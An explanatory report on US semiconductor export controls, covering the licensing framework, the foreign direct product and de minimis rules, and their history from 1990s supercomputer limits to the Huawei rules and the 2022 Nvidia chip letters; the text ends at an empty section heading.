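# Closing loopholes in US semiconductor export controls: the policy instruments and their history

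## How US chip export controls work and where gaps arise

The United States restricts exports of advanced computer chips, and of the equipment that makes them, mainly to China. Most of these chips are processors that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and the American company Nvidia designs the best known of them. The government says it wants to limit China's access to computing power with military uses. The present controls date from October 2022, and the government has rewritten them repeatedly, often because Chinese companies were still getting chips or computing power in ways the previous version had not blocked.

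Most of these rules require the seller to apply for a license rather than banning the sale outright, and officials then decide how readily to grant it. A gap exists where a sale the government would want to stop either needs no license or goes ahead without the one it needs.

### The act and the agencies

The legal basis for US chip export controls is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It governs "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses; the State Department licenses weapons exports under a separate law. No such statute was in force for nearly all of 1994 to 2018. Congress had let the previous one lapse, and presidents maintained the controls under emergency powers (Congressional Research Service, *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*, 2021). The 2018 act has no expiry date.

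The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which put the act into effect, and issues the licenses. The act requires the secretary of commerce to consult the secretaries of state, defense and energy. Other parts of the government sometimes write the rules. When BIS (2026) announced its November 2026 rule on remote access to chips, it described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

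Congress's policy statement in the U.S. Code's *Title 50* (2021) allows the government to use export controls only after fully considering their effect on the American economy, and "only to the extent necessary" for security or foreign policy. Congress also acknowledged there that controls are generally less effective when one country alone imposes them on goods widely available elsewhere. Both points bear on later arguments about whether a given gap was a mistake.

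### One shipment, four questions

Suppose a data center company in Osaka orders a thousand Nvidia H200 processors from a dealer in California. Whether the dealer needs an export license depends on what the goods are, where they are going, who will receive them and what the recipient will do with them. Any one of these factors can be enough to require a license.

The dealer starts by classifying the goods. Every controlled item has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), and the one for advanced AI chips is 3A090. The main test for that code is total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. An H200 performs about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so its TPP is roughly 15,800, above the main threshold of 4,800. The H200 therefore falls under 3A090, and a server full of H200s falls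 under a companion code, 4A090. A much weaker chip would fall under a code with lighter requirements.

The next step is to check the destination. The EAR sort countries into groups, and China belongs to Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. H200s bound for Shanghai need a license for that reason alone. Japan is in none of the groups that the chip rules cover, so the Osaka order doesn't need a license on the basis of its destination.

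A sale may still fail because of who the buyer is. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign companies, institutes and people to whom exports need a license, which officials often refuse. A committee from several departments adds a name when it has specific grounds to believe that the party is acting, or may act, against US security or foreign policy interests. Each entry states which goods need a license, and for many entries that means everything subject to the EAR, including ordinary goods. Advanced chips are also subject to a nationality test. If a buyer in Osaka has a parent company in Shenzhen, the dealer needs a license even if the chips never enter China. BIS (2026) restated this rule in guidance dated May 31, 2026.

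Finally, an end-use control requires a license because of what someone will do with an item, whatever its classification or destination. Such uses have included supercomputers and advanced chip factories in China. The November 2026 rule added data centers that supply Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power, equal to about 760 H200s. A fully Japanese data center in Osaka could therefore trigger a license requirement because of its customers.

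End-use controls generally depend on what the exporter knows. Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials may infer it from willful blindness. But a seller deceived by a careful buyer has often broken no end-use rule, even though the chips have been diverted.

If the dealer needs a license and no license exception applies, the outcome depends on the license review policy. Officials normally deny an application under a "presumption of denial" and weigh the facts under "case-by-case" review. BIS can change that policy without changing the license requirement. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) did this for H200s bound for China, moving them from presumed denial to case-by-case review, subject to conditions. Oddly, a Shenzhen company that orders H200s directly from the United States for use in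 China may now get case-by-case review, while its subsidiary in Osaka faces a presumption of denial.

The application goes first to BIS. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy may review any application, and a department that misses its deadline counts as having no objection. Disagreements climb a ladder, which the Congressional Research Service set out as follows:

| Stage | Who decides | Time allowed |
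|---|---|---|
| First look | BIS grants, returns or refers the application, or gives notice of denial | 9 days |
| Agency review | State, Defense and Energy recommend approval or denial | 30 days |
| Operating Committee | The chair, whom the commerce secretary selects | 14 days, then 5 to appeal |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Assistant secretaries, by majority vote | 11 days, then 5 to appeal |
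| Export Administration Review Board | The four department secretaries, by majority vote | 11 days, then 5 to appeal |
| President | The president alone | No limit |

The stages before the president total 90 days, the limit for the whole interagency process, though requests for more information can pause the count. Commerce chairs every level, and at the lowest level the chair usually decides alone. A department that wants to block a sale must therefore be willing to have a political appointee appeal, and must cite a legal basis for the appeal.

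### Goods made abroad

These controls apply to items "subject to the EAR", which include nearly everything made in the United States, wherever it goes. Foreign products are harder to classify, and two rules decide most cases.

Under the de minimis rule, a foreign-made product containing controlled US components stays outside US jurisdiction if those components make up a small enough share of its value. The ceiling is usually 25 percent for sales to China and 10 percent for a few countries, such as Iran and North Korea. For example, a German company can ship a $100,000 instrument to China without a US license if it contains $20,000 of American parts that would themselves need a license for China. If it contains $30,000 of such parts, the company may need a license and must go through the same four questions as the dealer in California. For some goods, BIS allows no de minimis share. The November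 2026 rule is one example, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

An advanced chip made in Taiwan may contain no American parts. The foreign direct product rule can still cover it because of how it was made. BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* (2024) contains several versions of the rule, and the one for advanced computing works in three steps.

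Suppose a designer in Shanghai orders an AI processor from a Taiwanese foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. The chip is subject to the EAR, as if it had come from the United States, if three tests are met. First, the chip must be the direct product of certain US technology or software, or come from a plant in which a "major component" is itself such a product. A major component is any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. This test is very broad because advanced chip factories depend heavily on American tools. Second, the chip must fall under 3A090 or a related code. Third, the foundry must know that the chip is going to one of the restricted countries, or to a company anywhere in the world with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country.

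That settles only jurisdiction, not whether the foundry needs a license. BIS reorganized the rules in 2022 partly to make that distinction clear. It explained in the Federal Register (2022) that it had gathered the direct product rules into the part of the EAR that defines what the regulations cover, and had moved the license requirements for listed companies elsewhere.

A chip too weak for 3A090 is excluded at the second step, but BIS has removed that exclusion for certain companies. These companies have a footnote next to their names on the Entity List, and the direct product rules for footnotes 1 and 4 have no performance test. Under those rules, almost any foreign product of the specified US technology comes under the EAR if the company is a party to the deal or if the product will go into something the company makes or buys. A compliance officer therefore has to consider the production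 method, the product and the buyer together. BIS publishes the *Foreign Direct Product Rules Analysis Table* to help with this, and has kept adding to the rules the table summarizes, most heavily in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024).

### The kinds of gap

Each test in this system has an edge, and buyers and sellers find the edges. Six kinds of gap recur in the history of the chip rules:

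- A product just under a threshold: a designer adjusts a chip until its specifications fall below the control line, as Nvidia did for China before BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) redrew the line.
- A foreign-made substitute: the buyer turns to a supplier whose goods are outside the EAR.
- An unlisted subsidiary: a company on the Entity List buys through an affiliate whose name is not there.
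- A third country: chips go to a place where the sale needs no license, and then travel on or serve a Chinese owner where they are.
- A service in place of a shipment: a Chinese company rents computing power over a network and never receives a chip.
- Weak enforcement: the rule covers the sale, but nobody checks where the goods went.

The service gap comes from how the act defines an export, which is chiefly as the shipment or transmission of an "item" out of the country. An item is a commodity, software or technology, and rented computing time is not obviously any of these. In November 2026, BIS stayed within this definition by requiring a license for the chips and servers that go into the data center, and for later changes in their use.

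Foreign substitutes differ from other gaps because the legal remedy may be to loosen the control. The act calls for a process to judge whether a comparable foreign item is available in large enough quantities to make a US control ineffective, and a company denied a license can sometimes win an appeal on that ground. Alternatively, the United States can try to persuade the other country to adopt the same control, and the act directs the president to seek such cooperation. A third option is to extend the direct product rule, but the rule covers only producers who still rely on American technology.

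A criminal violation of export controls can bring up to 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million, and under the 2018 act a civil fine could reach $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. But few staff were available to find violations. In 2021 the Congressional Research Service counted 23 field offices in the United States and export control officers in seven foreign countries, for a system that covers all kinds of dual-use goods worldwide. Embassy staff help with checks before and after shipment, but a license condition on a data center abroad does little unless someone visits to check compliance.

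### How the government closes a gap, and reopens it

A president can begin closing loopholes with a memorandum that orders departments to review the rules. President Trump signed one in January 2025, on his first day back in office, directing departments to find ways to eliminate loopholes in export controls. Such a memorandum sets priorities and deadlines but doesn't change license requirements, so exporters can keep selling under the existing rules until BIS acts.

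The usual next step is an interim final rule, which takes effect on or soon after publication, while the public can still comment. Nearly all the large chip rules have taken this form. Adding a company to the Entity List is narrower and doesn't require new criteria for what to control, but it stops working once the company finds a way to buy under another name.

BIS can act even faster with an "is informed" letter. The act lets it tell a person "individually by specific notice" that an export needs a license. Nvidia and AMD received such letters about their AI chips in August 2022, weeks before BIS published its first rule on those chips. The letter binds only its recipient, so a rival with a similar product may keep selling, and the public may learn of the restriction only if the recipient discloses it.

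A company can ask BIS for an advisory opinion on how the rules apply to its plans, and BIS answers in writing. Other companies then read the answer for guidance, so an opinion can create a gap as easily as close one. A 2009 opinion on rented computing mattered in this way for years. BIS also issues general guidance, such as its May 2026 document on Chinese subsidiaries abroad. That document imposed nothing new, as a law firm's note, *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026), explained. It confirmed a requirement from November 2023. Exporters had become unsure of that requirement after BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a later and larger rule that overlapped with it.

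Congress can also write a control into statute. This is slow, and in early December 2026 lawmakers were still arguing over chip provisions in the annual defense bill. But BIS cannot suspend a statute when policy changes, which is a large part of why legislation appeals to members who doubt the agency will keep its controls in place.

Most federal agencies must publish a proposed rule, take comments and respond to them before the final version takes effect, and a court can strike the rule down as arbitrary. The 2018 act, at 50 U.S.C. § 4821, exempts export controls from these rulemaking and judicial review provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act, with narrow exceptions. The president must still notify one committee in each house of Congress beforehand and explain the change. Companies can still sue on constitutional grounds or argue that BIS went beyond the act, but they cannot use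 the most common means of challenging a regulation.

A good argument for the exemption is that a 60-day comment period on a proposed chip control would give Chinese buyers 60 days to stock up. BIS put the November 2026 rule on public display on November 16, and it took effect on November 19, with comments open until January.

BIS can also suspend its rules without notice or comment. On September 30, 2025, it published the Affiliates Rule, which extended Entity List restrictions to unlisted companies that listed parties own by half or more. Six weeks later, BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) suspended the rule for a year, and in November 2026 *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension to January 10, 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) tied the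 extension to the truce between Washington and Beijing. An agency under the ordinary procedure would have had to build a public record for the reversal and defend it in court. Because BIS had to do neither, the government can use its rules as bargaining chips in a way it cannot use most regulations.

This burdens exporters. The AI Diffusion framework remained in the regulations for a year and a half after BIS stopped enforcing it, and Morrison Foerster described a lack of clarity throughout that period about which parts still applied. Congress had asked in the act for a system that is "transparent, predictable, and timely", and BIS has done better on timeliness than on transparency or predictability.

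### Whether a gap is a loophole

Officials and journalists usually call these gaps loopholes. BIS presented its October 2023 package as closing loopholes in the previous year's rules, according to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. Dille (2026) applied the word to remote access in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*. The word implies that someone has exploited an oversight, which is sometimes a fair description.

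Often, though, the government leaves gaps on purpose. Without the de minimis rule, foreign manufacturers would have a strong reason to design American parts out of their products. Performance thresholds also have to be set somewhere, and the rules permit companies to sell products that fall below them. The Congressional Research Service (2021) found that BIS had removed license requirements for much of the technology trade with China over the years, partly because the goods had become widely available and partly because American companies pressed for the business. The subsidiary gap also remains open by choice while the Affiliates Rule, which the government wrote to close it, is suspended.

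Calling remote access a "gap" can have legal consequences. In its November 2026 rule, BIS made assertions about the legal status of data centers that had already been serving Chinese companies remotely, and Morrison Foerster called those assertions "contestable". The operators may be liable if the older rules already covered what they did, but they did nothing unlawful if remote access was a real gap until that month.

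## From supercomputer limits to the Huawei rules, 1990s to 2021

Decades before it wrote rules for AI chips, the United States limited sales of fast computers. For most of the Cold War it worked with its allies through CoCom, a coordinating committee founded in 1949 to keep Western technology from the Soviet bloc. Members kept a common list of restricted goods and could block each other's sales. CoCom ended in 1994, partly because its members no longer agreed on which countries to restrict (McLoughlin and Fergusson 2006, *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*). Under its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, members cannot veto each other's sales, and one member may sell what another has refused to sell.

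The United States and Japan made nearly all supercomputers, and in 1984 the two governments made a separate agreement to coordinate sales to other countries, including non-communist ones that CoCom did not cover.

The rules measured a computer's performance in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Engineers calculated this figure from the machine's specifications, so it represented a maximum speed rather than the speed of running a particular program. The calculation also adjusted for the length of the numbers, counting a 32-bit operation as two-thirds of a 64-bit one. Total processing performance, today's measure for AI chips, likewise combines speed with bit length. The Commerce Department required a license for exports above 195 MTOPS in 1992 and above 1,500 MTOPS in 1994.

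### The four tiers of 1996

President Clinton announced a much larger relaxation in October 1995. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996) put it into effect the following January. (The bureau was renamed the Bureau of Industry and Security in 2002.) The rule sorted every country into one of four tiers. The AI Diffusion framework of January 2025 used a different version of this tier system.

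| Tier | Examples | Fastest computer allowed without an individual license |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Western Europe, Japan, Canada, Australia | No limit |
| 2 | South Korea, Poland, South Africa, most of Latin America | 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | China, Russia, India, Pakistan, the Middle East | 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military or weapons-related ones |
| 4 | Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan, Syria | Almost none |

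The double limit in tier 3 was an early end-use control. In the bureau's example, an exporter could send a 5,000-MTOPS graphics workstation to a civilian customer in India without a license, but needed a license if the customer designed missiles. The exporter had to determine which kind of customer it had, a job the government had previously done through licensing.

Clinton's officials relied heavily on a 1995 Stanford University study. It concluded that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already too common to control, and that those of up to 7,000 MTOPS would be by 1997. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, examined the decision in *Export Controls* (1998) and found the evidence weak. The study had no data to support its claim about which computers could be controlled. It also did not assess how countries such as China could use the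 computers for weapons, although that was part of the assignment, because the government did not collect the necessary information. Officials also could not explain why they had chosen a threshold of 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers when the study they relied on considered all computers below 4,000 MTOPS too common to control.

The Commerce Department replied that GAO was applying an outdated Cold War test by asking whether foreign companies sold comparable machines. The department argued that technology had spread too widely for that to matter. GAO pointed out that the test was still in the law. It also found that China and Russia could not readily buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restrictions.

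The new limits quickly reduced the number of licenses the government approved for high-performance computers, from 395 in fiscal 1995 to 42 in fiscal 1997. From January 1996 to September 1997, exporters sent 77 such machines to China without individual licenses.

### Computers for Russian weapons laboratories

In January 1997 Viktor Mikhailov, Russia's minister of atomic energy, announced that his ministry had acquired American supercomputers. He said Russia would use them to simulate nuclear explosions now that it had agreed to stop testing. Neither of the suppliers, Silicon Graphics and IBM, had a license for the sales.

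Silicon Graphics had shipped four machines in September 1996 to Chelyabinsk-70, one of Russia's two main centers for designing warheads. The Arms Control Association put their price at $650,000. With extra processors, each could reach 4,400 MTOPS, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Russia’s Nuclear Labs Get U.S. Supercomputers*. That speed lay between the two tier 3 limits, where the need for a license depended on the buyer. The company said the laboratory wanted to model radioactive pollution, and that it had not known Chelyabinsk-70 was a nuclear site. But a 1995 Commerce Department guide for exporters had listed the laboratory's product line as "development of nuclear weapons". At about the same time as the sale, Hewlett-Packard did apply for a license to fill a similar order from the laboratory, and the government refused it.

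IBM's case was worse. Its subsidiary for Eastern Europe began negotiating with Arzamas-16, the other main weapons laboratory, in early 1995. In February 1996 it applied for a license to sell a related model, and the Commerce Department rejected the application that October. By then the subsidiary had sold 16 computers through two Russian companies, and it sold another in November, according to the Arms Control Association's *IBM Fined $8.67 Million for Supercomputer Sale* (1998). The sales totaled $2.1 million. According to court papers cited by Miller (1998), a *Washington Post* reporter, IBM's Moscow office told headquarters that the machines were for oil field research. A Russian employee of IBM then installed most of them at the weapons laboratory. A rule that depends on the exporter's knowledge can therefore fail when headquarters doesn't know what a local office is doing.

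The subsidiary pleaded guilty and paid a criminal fine of $8.5 million, about four times the value of the sales, plus a civil penalty of $171,000. The Bureau of Export Administration credited it with cooperating fully (*IBM East Europe/Asia Ltd. Fined $8.5 Million for Illegal Exports*, 1998). Russia refused to send IBM's machines back, but in October 1999, after two years of talks, it moved 16 of them from the laboratory to a commercial computing center in the same town. Silicon Graphics later pleaded guilty to two felony charges and agreed to pay $1 million in criminal fines and $182,000 in civil penalties, BIS announced.

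In 1997 a Hong Kong distributor for Sun Microsystems allegedly sold a computer without a license to a military research institute in Changsha, China. The computer came back to the United States that November.

### Advance notice and inspections

Congress responded in the defense authorization act for fiscal 1998, which Clinton signed in November 1997. The act required exporters to notify the government before shipping any computer between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country, even to a civilian buyer. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Exports of High Performance Computers Under License Exception CTP* (1998) set out the procedure. The bureau passed each notice to the other departments within 24 hours, and they had nine days to object. If any of them objected, the notice became a license application. Otherwise, the exporter could ship on the eleventh day. Unlike the ordinary licensing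 process, this one had no provision for pausing the deadlines.

The act required the Commerce Department to visit every computer above 2,000 MTOPS after it reached a tier 3 country. It also barred the president from raising the notice threshold until six months after sending Congress a justification.

Before the act passed, figures from William Reinsch, who ran the bureau, had implied about two notices a week, according to the Wisconsin Project's *New U.S. Controls on Supercomputers*. In the first 13 months the government received 938, or about 16 a week. GAO's *Export Controls* (September 1999) reports that officials let 828 of the proposed exports proceed and objected to 101, while the other nine notices were incomplete. The 101 became license applications, of which the government approved 16, denied six and returned 79 without action, which in practice also blocked the sale. Nine of the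 proposed buyers that drew objections had earlier received similar computers without a license.

This is fairly good evidence that the departments knew things about customers that exporters did not. For example, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency objected to 29 sales to Chinese telecommunications customers because the customers had close ties to the military. But some exporters withdrew their applications and substituted computers just under 2,000 MTOPS, which needed neither a notice nor a license. Chip designers also kept their products just under the control thresholds 25 years later.

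In the first year, the Commerce Department completed inspection visits for only 104 of 390 exported computers. Of the unchecked computers, 187 had gone to China. Beijing had refused all such visits until June 1998, and the agreement it then signed did not cover many of the earlier shipments. All 104 completed visits had favorable results, but an unfinished visit found that two computers had apparently gone to a military user.

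Inspectors could visit to confirm that a computer was at the right address, and they had instructions to note its serial number, any upgrades, and whether anyone had remote access to it. It was much harder to establish what the owner computed on it. Officials at the Energy Department's laboratories told GAO in 1998 that a computer's use was easy to conceal. An expert would have to examine the machine's internal data to determine its use, which was costly and which few foreign owners would welcome. Some licenses allowed the US government to inspect logs or monitor a machine remotely, but Commerce officials said they did neither and left monitoring to the exporter.

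Little had improved five years later. GAO's *Export Controls* (2004), which covered all kinds of dual-use goods, found that the Commerce Department had checked 428 of the 7,680 licenses it approved for countries of concern in fiscal 2000 to 2002, or about 6 percent. Agents had rated 62 of those checks favorable without seeing the item. Only five of the 25 foreign companies GAO visited had a copy of the license conditions they were supposed to follow. The department objected that GAO was exaggerating the role of these checks in enforcement, although in its own guidance it called them the first line of defense once goods had left the country.

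### Why the thresholds kept rising

The limit for civilian buyers in tier 3 rose 27-fold in six years, from 7,000 MTOPS in 1996 to 12,300 in July 1999, 20,000 and then 28,000 in 2000, 85,000 in January 2001 and 190,000 in 2002. Ordinary processors were improving so fast that a fixed limit soon applied to office equipment.

GAO documented this in *Export Controls* (1999), its second report of that title that year, published in November. Single processors from AMD and Motorola already exceeded 2,000 MTOPS. One Intel Pentium III Xeon was rated at 1,283, but a server with eight of them was rated at 8,983, well over the civilian limit at the time. The president's new limits followed the manufacturers' product plans. The limits of 6,500 for military buyers and 12,300 for civilians were just above the ratings of servers with four and eight of the Pentium processors due the following summer, which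 were 6,250 and 12,251.

The White House argued that there was no performance level below which computers lost their military value, so it made sense to control only those that were still scarce. It added that the armed forces depended on a healthy American computer industry. GAO accepted that performance was rising quickly, but found that the president's report to Congress lacked an assessment required by the 1998 act of how military use of the newly decontrolled computers would affect US security. A June 1998 Energy Department study had addressed part of that question, finding that fast computers could help China's nuclear weapons program more than those of the other countries it considered, particularly under a ban on nuclear testing.

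By the end of 2000, clusters had made the exact limit less important, because anyone could link cheap computers and have them share a calculation. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) cited clusters built from readily available parts that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, when the limit for a single machine was 28,000. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory warned in an analysis that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security". Scientists at Los Alamos told GAO that clusters were harder to run than to build, because without a vendor's software the owner had to schedule the work by hand. Still, GAO concluded that controls on individual machines no longer worked. Two outside expert panels also recommended dropping MTOPS.

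The Stanford researchers had therefore been roughly right about the direction of the technology, even if GAO was right that they had not proved their case. In his last month in office, Clinton said he would have ended the computer controls if not for the 1998 act, and he recommended that his successor seek its repeal. The House voted down repeal in 2003, by 217 to 207. By 2004 a new desktop computer typically reached 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS. In December 2005 the Wassenaar members replaced MTOPS with a measure based on trillions of 64-bit operations per second, and the United States adopted it the next year.

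In January 2003, the Bush administration lifted export controls on most general-purpose processors. Exporters still needed licenses to sell them to terrorist-supporting states and to military users in countries such as China. A Chinese civilian institute could therefore buy as many Intel processors as it liked and assemble them into a supercomputer.

### Intel and the Chinese supercomputers

In 2013, China's National University of Defense Technology completed Tianhe-2, then the world's fastest supercomputer, with about 32,000 Intel Xeon processors and 48,000 Xeon Phi accelerators. The university planned to roughly double the machine's speed with more Intel parts.

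In August 2014, the Commerce Department informed Intel that it needed a license to supply processors for certain Chinese supercomputer projects. Intel applied, and the department refused. In February 2015, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added China's National University of Defense Technology and the national supercomputing centers in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin to the Entity List. BIS said the university had used American processors to build two supercomputers believed to support work on nuclear explosives. The license refusal became public that April. Other Chinese buyers could still get the processors freely, because the control applied only to particular buyers and uses.

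The denial delayed the upgrade of Tianhe-2, whose builders eventually replaced the Intel accelerators with their own designs. China still took first place in the supercomputer rankings in June 2016 with Sunway TaihuLight, a machine in Wuxi that used Chinese-designed processors and was nearly three times as fast as Tianhe-2. Some critics blamed the denial for pushing China toward its own chips. The denial probably strengthened the case for spending on them, but the program behind the Sunway processors was already years old in 2015. BIS listed more Chinese supercomputer companies and centers in June 2019 and April 2021.

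### Huawei and chips from abroad

The Entity List was a much weaker tool against a company that bought most of its chips outside the United States. On May 16, 2019, BIS listed Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecommunications equipment, along with 68 of its foreign affiliates. The US government had already charged the company with violating sanctions on Iran. BIS added another 46 affiliates in August. Suppliers needed a license to sell Huawei anything subject to the EAR, and BIS reviewed applications with a presumption of denial.

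A temporary general license initially eased the restrictions by allowing certain dealings with Huawei, chiefly to keep existing networks and phones running. BIS repeatedly extended it, eventually to August 13, 2020, as JD Supra's *BIS Amends Direct Product Rule* (2020) noted. Covington's *Commerce Department Amends Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule, Further Restricting Transfers to Huawei* (2020) added in a footnote that not every Huawei subsidiary was on the Entity List.

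The larger gap was in jurisdiction. Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon designed processors for Huawei phones and had Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) make them. TSMC used American machines, but the finished chips contained few or no American parts, so they fell under the de minimis ceiling. The foreign direct product rule didn't cover them either, because it then applied mainly to products that were controlled for national security reasons and came from US technology controlled for the same reasons. Ordinary phone processors did not meet that test. Even American companies used the gap. In June 2019, the memory maker Micron said it had resumed some shipments to Huawei after concluding that those products were not subject to the EAR.

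Officials considered lowering the de minimis ceiling for Huawei from 25 percent to 10 percent, which would still not have covered chips with no American content. The proposal stalled after the Defense Department objected in January 2020 that lost sales would hurt American chipmakers.

In May 2020, BIS began restricting Huawei's chips based on how they were made. It amended the foreign direct product rule, in a notice published in the Federal Register as *Export Administration Regulations* (2020), to cover Huawei and its listed affiliates. Baker McKenzie (2020) counted 114 of these affiliates. The amendment created footnote 1 on the Entity List. Akin Gump's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls over Foreign-Made Items* (2020) described the change as an extension of US controls to Huawei's contract manufacturing. The first part of the amendment covered items that Huawei itself produced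 or developed with specified US software or technology, such as a chip design made with American software. The second covered chips that a foreign factory made to Huawei's design, if equipment essential to their production was American or was itself the direct product of specified US technology.

Under the second part, a foundry needed a license if the chip's design came from Huawei's software or technology, the factory used the specified equipment, and the foundry knew the chip was going to Huawei. TSMC almost certainly met the equipment condition.

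The rule took effect on May 15, but chips already in production by then could still go to Huawei until September 14 (Greenberg Traurig, *US Commerce Department Issues New Export Restrictions Targeting Huawei*, 2020). Huawei used those four months to stockpile chips. TSMC took no new orders from Huawei after May 15 and said in July that it would stop shipments when the period ended.

But the May rule applied only to chips that Huawei had helped design. Huawei could give up its own designs and keep making phones with finished processors bought from another designer, such as MediaTek in Taiwan, even if TSMC had made those processors on the same American machines.

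BIS closed this gap on August 17, 2020, by dropping the requirement that Huawei have designed the item. A foreign-made product now needed a license if it was made with the specified technology or equipment and the seller knew that Huawei was a party to the deal or that the product would go into Huawei's goods. BIS's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* described the revision as a response to public comments. The same rule added 38 more affiliates to the list and replaced the temporary general license with a narrower authorization.

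Take a phone processor that TSMC makes in Taiwan on American equipment, with no American parts in it, and sells for use in a Huawei phone. The license requirement changed as follows:

| Rule in force | If HiSilicon designed the chip | If MediaTek designed the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List alone, from May 2019 | No license needed | No license needed |
| First Huawei rule, from May 2020 | License needed | No license needed |
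| Extended rule, from August 2020 | License needed | License needed |

In August 2020, the head of Huawei's consumer business said the company would have to stop producing its most advanced phone chips in mid-September. That November, Huawei sold its budget phone brand, Honor, to a group of Chinese buyers. Honor was not on the Entity List and, once separate from Huawei, could buy American and Taiwanese chips again. Huawei later found other ways to obtain advanced chips made abroad.

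### Seagate's hard drives

The August rule also applied to much simpler products than processors, including hard disk drives. Seagate, Western Digital and Toshiba made nearly all the world's hard disk drives. Western Digital and Toshiba stopped selling to Huawei when the rule took effect. Seagate decided that it did not need a license and became Huawei's only supplier of the drives. Between August 2020 and September 2021, it sold Huawei more than 7.4 million drives for about $1.1 billion.

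BIS alleged that Seagate had misread the rule by considering only the last stage of manufacturing. The rule covered every essential stage, and Seagate's factories used machines based on American technology earlier in the process. In April 2023, Seagate agreed to pay $300 million over five years, in installments, to settle the case. It was the largest penalty BIS had imposed on its own. BIS also suspended an order barring Seagate from exporting, on condition that the company commit no further violations.

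The penalty was more than double BIS's estimate of Seagate's profit on the sales. The legal maximum was about $2.2 billion, twice the value of the transactions. The case made foreign suppliers more careful, but it came 19 months after the last shipment. Seagate's executives had said publicly in September 2020 that they saw no need to stop the sales, and a Senate committee's Republican staff criticized the sales in a report a year later.

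### Licenses for Huawei, and the listing of SMIC

Many other suppliers kept selling to Huawei legally, so the controls were considerably looser in practice than the text of the rules suggested. For chips and other items that supported only 4G or older networks, the August 2020 rule allowed case-by-case review instead of a presumption of denial. Qualcomm received a license that autumn for 4G phone chips. Between November 2020 and April 2021, the government approved 113 licenses for Huawei's suppliers, worth about $61 billion, according to figures the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in October 2021. The Commerce Department cautioned that companies often ship much less than their licenses allow. The Trump administration revoked some Huawei licenses in its last days in January 2021, and the Biden administration revoked others in 2024.

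The government also restricted Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest foundry and Huawei's most likely alternative to TSMC. In September 2020, BIS sent letters to some of SMIC's American suppliers requiring licenses to sell to the company, because of the risk that its products would reach the Chinese military. On December 18, BIS put SMIC on the Entity List, citing its links to China's military industry.

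The license review policy was less severe than the announcement suggested. BIS would presume denial only for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nanometers or below, the most advanced manufacturing processes, and would review everything else case by case. Most chipmaking machines can make several generations of chips, so sellers could argue that a given machine was not uniquely required for the newest. SMIC's entry also lacked the footnote that applied the Huawei version of the foreign direct product rule, so many foreign-made tools remained outside US control. In the same five months covered by the House committee's Huawei figures, the government approved more than nine in ten applications for sales to SMIC, granting 188 licenses worth nearly $42 billion.

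## Performance thresholds and the chips designed to fit under them, 2022 and 2023

By mid-2022 the US government could stop a Taiwanese foundry from making phone chips for Huawei, but almost any other Chinese company could buy the world's fastest AI processors without a license. The controls then in force targeted particular buyers and uses. From August 2022 BIS went back to controlling exports by performance, as the government had done with computers in the 1990s, but now it measured the chip rather than the whole computer.

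### The letters of August 2022

On August 26, 2022, the US government told Nvidia that, effective immediately, it needed a license to export its A100 and H100 chips to China or Russia. The A100 was then Nvidia's main product for training AI models, and the H100 was about to replace it. The requirement also covered Hong Kong and any system containing the chips, according to the company's disclosure, quoted in WorldECR's *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to ‘transition’ operations out of China* (2022). The law firm Mayer Brown (2022), citing Reuters, noted that Nvidia's American rival AMD also received new license requirements. AMD said these would stop sales of its MI250 chip to China, but it believed they would not stop sales of the older MI100.

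These were "is informed" letters, which BIS rarely used, according to another law firm, Lowenstein Sandler (2022). The firm traced the authority for Nvidia's letter to a section of the EAR on military end uses, which lets BIS require a license when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military user in China, Russia or a few other countries. BIS did not have to show that any particular buyer of A100s was military.

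Finanzen.at reported that the requirement could affect about $400 million of Nvidia's expected sales to China that quarter if customers refused its alternative products. Nvidia sold nothing to Russia. Its shares fell 6.6 percent in after-hours trading on the day of the disclosure. The company also warned that it might not finish developing the H100 on time because some of that work took place in China. Within days, the government authorized the exports needed for the work.

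The letter also required Nvidia to get a license for any future chip that roughly equaled the A100 in both peak performance and the speed at which it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia therefore knew, six weeks before BIS published its rule, that a chip with all of the A100's processing power but a slower connection would not need a license.

### The two-part test

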